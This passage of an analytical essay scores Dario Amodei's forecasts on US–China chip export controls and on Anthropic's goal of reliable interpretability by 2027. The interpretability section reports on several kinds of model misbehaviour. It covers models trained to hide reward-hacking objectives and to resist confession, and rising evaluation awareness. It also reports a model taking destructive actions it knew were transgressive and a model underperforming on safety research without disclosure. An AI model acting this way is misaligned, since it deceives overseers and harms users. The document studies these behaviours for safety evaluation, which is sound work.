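His forecast about reasoning models did worse. He called early 2025 a "crossover point" at which several companies could build good ones, and wrote that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending on reinforcement learning grew. He gave no deadline, but Chinese companies are still building good ones nearly two years later, which is surely too long to count as "rapidly". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the best Chinese models as several months or more behind. That is about the same gap Amodei saw in early 2025, when he compared V3 with US models 7–10 months older. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open-weight models (those anyone can download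 and run) small enough for a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less.

### Who has the chips

Amodei wrote that several US companies would "definitely" have millions of chips in 2026–2027. The deadline is the end of 2027, but the prediction already looks likely to come true. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. A current Nvidia chip costs roughly $40,000, so a million would cost about $40 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings.

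He was also right that Chinese chips would not compete soon. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and its best one has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. In total processing power, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

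The main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it made nothing else, but those dies are of little use without memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

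In a footnote, Amodei predicted that the gap between Chinese and American clusters would "grow greatly" in the next generation. In early 2025 DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 2–3 times as many. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a gap of roughly 14x. The two comparisons use Chinese sites owned by different companies, but the gap widened too much for that to be the whole explanation. The comparisons cover only computing power inside large Chinese data centres, and Chinese companies had other sources of it.

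### Smuggled and rented chips

Amodei argued that export controls could work despite smuggling on DeepSeek's scale. A country might hide $1 billion of purchases, he wrote, but hiding $10 billion would be hard, and a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. This looks like the essay's worst forecast. *US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip draws 1.5–2 kilowatts, including its share of the server equipment, that is 750,000 to a million chips. They would have cost $15–20 billion at the price Amodei gave for DeepSeek's chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also cites trade data suggesting $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia alone.

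Renting computing power abroad was legal and about as important. In 2026, Chinese companies used foreign data centres with the computing power of a million H100s, more than Huawei's output that year, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in ServerNews' *China bypasses US sanctions through the cloud* (2026). Forecasters expected this to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

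US policy on chip exports to China changed repeatedly in 2025. Amodei wanted a ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell there. The government restricted it in April but relented that summer, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could supply until 2028 or 2029.

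A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats remote access to advanced chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. Existing customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or lose access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must also identify the end users, and that exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing. Amodei had anticipated the use of rented chips soon after publishing the essay, when he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that renting worried him less than sales because the US could cut it off instantly, but that someone would eventually have to stop it at scale.

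### Do export controls decide who gets powerful AI?

In the essay, Amodei wrote that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He argued that they would therefore largely determine whether China had powerful AI or only the US and its allies did. In April 2025 he added that the controls could give the US a lead of one to two years.

His cost curve makes it possible to check whether that lead is plausible. If two countries use equally good methods and one has *R* times as much computing power, the other can match its models once methods have improved by a factor of *R*. With costs falling *g*-fold a year:

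lead in years ≈ log(*R*) / log(*g*)

Nvidia will produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. At that ratio, the lead would be 2.3 years using Amodei's rate of 4x a year, or 1.4 years using Ho's 10x. Amodei's estimate of one to two years was therefore reasonable for a China that had only its own chips.

The actual lead is shorter than the year or more that Amodei had hoped for. In November 2026 he wrote that US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). At 4x a year, a lag of 6–12 months corresponds to only 2–4x less computing power. Chinese companies must have had either far more computing power than Huawei could supply or help in catching up, and the evidence points to both.

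Strictly speaking, his claim has not been disproved, because it was about well-enforced controls and these were not well enforced. But that makes it less useful than it sounded, because governments need to know what controls achieve with the enforcement they are likely to get. For almost two years, these controls did not produce a one-year lead. The lead may now be growing. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes it as stretching from 3–6 months to nine. Nobody has powerful AI yet, so we don't know whether China will get it at about the same time as the US.

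### Distillation as a rival explanation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can help a company catch up with fewer chips. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the computing power used to train the original. Distillation helps followers much more than leaders because it requires a better model to copy. Chinese companies that stayed a few months behind without overtaking fit that pattern, but a moderate chip shortage could also produce it.

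Amodei took no position in the essay on reports that DeepSeek had distilled American models. By September 2026, three US security agencies were accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing so on an industrial scale. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, and Ho also thinks it can't explain all of the catching up.

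The DeepSeek essay treated chips as decisive, but Anthropic has since widened its argument considerably. Its paper *2028* calls the chip controls "incredibly successful", but Anthropic also asks policymakers to disrupt distillation and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. The wider argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, because it sells the models that rivals would be copying.

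The next year may not show whether distillation or access to chips matters more, because American companies made distillation harder at about the same time as the government acted against smuggled and rented chips. If Chinese models now fall further behind, supporters of each measure will be able to say that it was the cause.

### The case that controls backfired

Some critics think export controls could never have decided the race. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer argues that DeepSeek succeeded by pushing known engineering methods to their limits with fewer resources, and that Amodei was still thinking in terms of an older kind of competition. But Amodei had already granted that DeepSeek's engineers were excellent. With more chips, they would presumably have done even better, so the argument explains why controls didn't stop DeepSeek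 but doesn't show that they had no effect.

Theft is a harder problem for Amodei's argument. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* pointed out that China could steal the first powerful models. Chips would still limit how many copies it could run, which matters a lot if the aim is a country of geniuses. But if China could run even a few copies, the US and its allies would no longer be the only ones with such models.

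Nvidia objects that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei. There is some evidence for this. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and reportedly used them for some of its training, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei never specified which stage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that Chinese chips and efficient open-weight models could put China at the centre of the world's AI industry.

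Amodei had told ChinaTalk that whether a company releases its model's weights was mostly "a red herring", because customers care about how good a model is. But in November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, partly because the models are easy to customise. Customers seem to value openness more than he expected.

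Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up on chips in 10–15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be 2026–2027, or 2030 at the latest. His case for controls therefore depends on powerful AI arriving when he expects. If it comes by 2030, Huawei will still be years behind and the controls will have done the US little harm. If it comes around 2040, Erdil's median for full automation, the controls will have given Huawei a protected home market for most of the period that mattered.

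## Interpretability by 2027

Another reason Amodei wanted export controls was that a lead over China could allow more time to learn how models work inside before they became too powerful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that an "MRI for AI", able to diagnose even very advanced models, would exist within 5–10 years.

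The window for the bet ends between April 2030 and April 2035, so nobody can judge it wrong before 2035. The goal is due much sooner. Read strictly, "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, which left Anthropic less than four weeks as of early December 2026, but a more generous reading allows until the end of 2027.

### What would count as reaching the goal

Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most", so anyone scoring the prediction has to. Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so researchers can calculate the share they find only for flaws they planted themselves, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A reliable tool must raise few false alarms as well as miss few problems, because a tool that flagged every model would never miss one. And a discovery should be credited to interpretability only if an investigator wouldn't have made it just by talking to the model.

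A fair test would use many different models, including some without flaws. Investigators using interpretability tools should detect more than half the kinds of flaw at least nine times out of ten, while rarely reporting flaws in models that have none. They should do clearly worse without the tools. The nine-out-of-ten threshold is arbitrary, but results so far are far below it.

### Features, circuits and a planted flaw

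A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons (the units that produce the numbers), and each neuron helps to represent many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that partly undoes this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of them:

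activation ≈ w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …, with almost all the weights at zero

Many features match ideas that people recognise, such as "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If Sonnet had a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

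Circuits are groups of features that work together in steps. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

None of this showed that the methods could find a dangerous flaw. Marks and colleagues tested that in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' errors, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth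 could only converse with it.

Amodei was encouraged that some teams had made good use of interpretability tools. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in earlier versions of this game, the tools worked by helping investigators trace odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. Outside an experiment, such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

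### Turning activations into English

The most important new method since the essay is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second do this accurately. The measure of success is:

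fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

The finished autoencoders score 0.6–0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times more training.

The descriptions can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the second copy to turn the edit into a change in the activation. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something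 the model was using, though the edit is crude, since it fails so often.

The method also helped researchers trace a problem they had not planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a non-native speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

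Anthropic repeated the hidden-motive game, this time without giving the AI investigator access to the training data. The investigator found the motive 12–15% of the time with the new tool, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Repeating the investigation would be of limited help, because on a real model nobody could tell the investigators which answer was right. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of finding the motive, 16 attempts would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁶) of finding it at least once. Even then, up to 15 of the 16 answers could be wrong.

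The descriptions can also be false. Some contain quotations that never appeared in the text the model was reading, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such errors don't become rarer with training. They are easy to catch by checking the text, but there is no similar check for false claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an improved version that can draw on several layers of the model and produces fewer false claims. The paper also reports that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks, so more computing power alone may not fix the tool.

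### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on safety and ability tests, with each new model. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first in which interpretability had a substantial role. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had a separate section for this kind of work. In June, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated it knew these actions were transgressive.

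Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only in tests, the tests are worthless. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check what a model actually believed, but this pattern is what one would expect if the tool measured something real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made test scenarios more realistic and found that the measured awareness fell.

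Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier 2026 models. But cheema notes that the card has little information on how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. This makes the 43% figure hard to interpret, because it would be harmless if awareness only made the model more careful about formatting, whereas even 4% would be alarming if awareness made it conceal bad intentions.

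The cards show that interpretability has become a routine part of Anthropic's testing, but they can't show what share of problems it catches. A developer can also know about a problem without being able to explain it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on safety research without disclosing it, and the company had not fully identified the reasons.

### How often the tools find problems

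Sheshadri and colleagues ran the broadest test on planted flaws. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests, and to resist confessing it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58% without looking inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group as a whole.

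They did help in individual cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two tools that only generated varied prompts reached 15. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the model's hidden behaviour, cheating on code tests, but the investigator never made the connection. So part of the problem was the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that later ones easily surpass. The benchmark also came out before natural language autoencoders. But it was lenient in one way, because the investigator knew there was something to find and so couldn't be penalised for false alarms on models with no hidden behaviour.

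Planted flaws may also be a poor guide to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted and tested which changes to the prompts made them stop. For example, a Google model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

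The researchers then asked AI agents to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. Each of the four authors had helped develop at least one of the tools, which makes the result more credible.

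The tools usually revealed both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The output of natural language autoencoders explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the same limitation in its title. Predicting an edit's effect differs from detecting a hidden motive, and a developer could learn the effect by trying the edit. Still, this is the closest available test of whether success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones, and it showed no benefit.

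Anthropic will therefore almost certainly not meet its goal by the strict date, and probably not by the end of 2027 either. Meeting the later date would take much better tools and a convincing way to test them on natural problems.

### Whether full understanding is possible

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from sparse autoencoders a month before Amodei's essay. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the autoencoders were worse at recognising harmful requests than linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering models and said it would instead choose specific safety problems, try simple methods first and measure whether they worked.

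Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already disputed the word "reliably". In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argued that the tools make too many errors to be trusted alone and should be one layer of defence among several. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further that month, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large models may be too complex to reduce to an explanation a person can grasp.

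That objection doesn't rule out Amodei's goal, because detecting most problems doesn't require understanding everything. A doctor can find a tumour without knowing what every cell is doing. Amodei wrote that progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter", and the discovery of the faulty training examples in Opus 4.6 illustrates this. Nanda's objection is harder to answer, because a partial understanding can miss the problem that matters most.

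The interpretability company Goodfire, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, replies that tests of behaviour fail too. For example, OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the extreme flattery in a 2025 update to ChatGPT, and users discovered it after release. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument, and the example doesn't show that interpretability would have caught the flaw, but it does explain why developers want interpretability as well as behavioural tests.

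### The race with model ability

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In June 2026 he suggested that powerful AI was likely between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but his bet puts the "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035. If both forecasts hold, powerful AI would exist for roughly two to eight years without a dependable way to examine it.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He thought even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. But two years would barely close the gap even on his most favourable dates. In 2025 he had been "quite skeptical" that companies could slow down at all, so his later call for a slowdown suggests he thinks the race is going badly.

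His expectation about where warnings would come from has not held up well either. In 2025 he thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI was dangerous. But the speed of AI progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents persuaded him to call for a slowdown, and people could see both without looking inside the models. Similarly, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to "low", up from "very low", it cited uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

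Faster AI progress could also help interpretability. AI agents already carry out audits, and each full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost $1–2. But heavier use of the tools creates a danger that Amodei pointed out in 2025. Interpretability is useful as an independent check, like an exam whose questions the student hasn't seen. The check gradually becomes less reliable if developers train a model to produce reassuring internal readings, or keep adjusting its training until the readings look good.

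In November 2026 Amodei wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", as well as on careful training and a willingness to hold the model back if something looks wrong. If powerful AI arrives on his schedule, developers will have to rely mainly on the last two.
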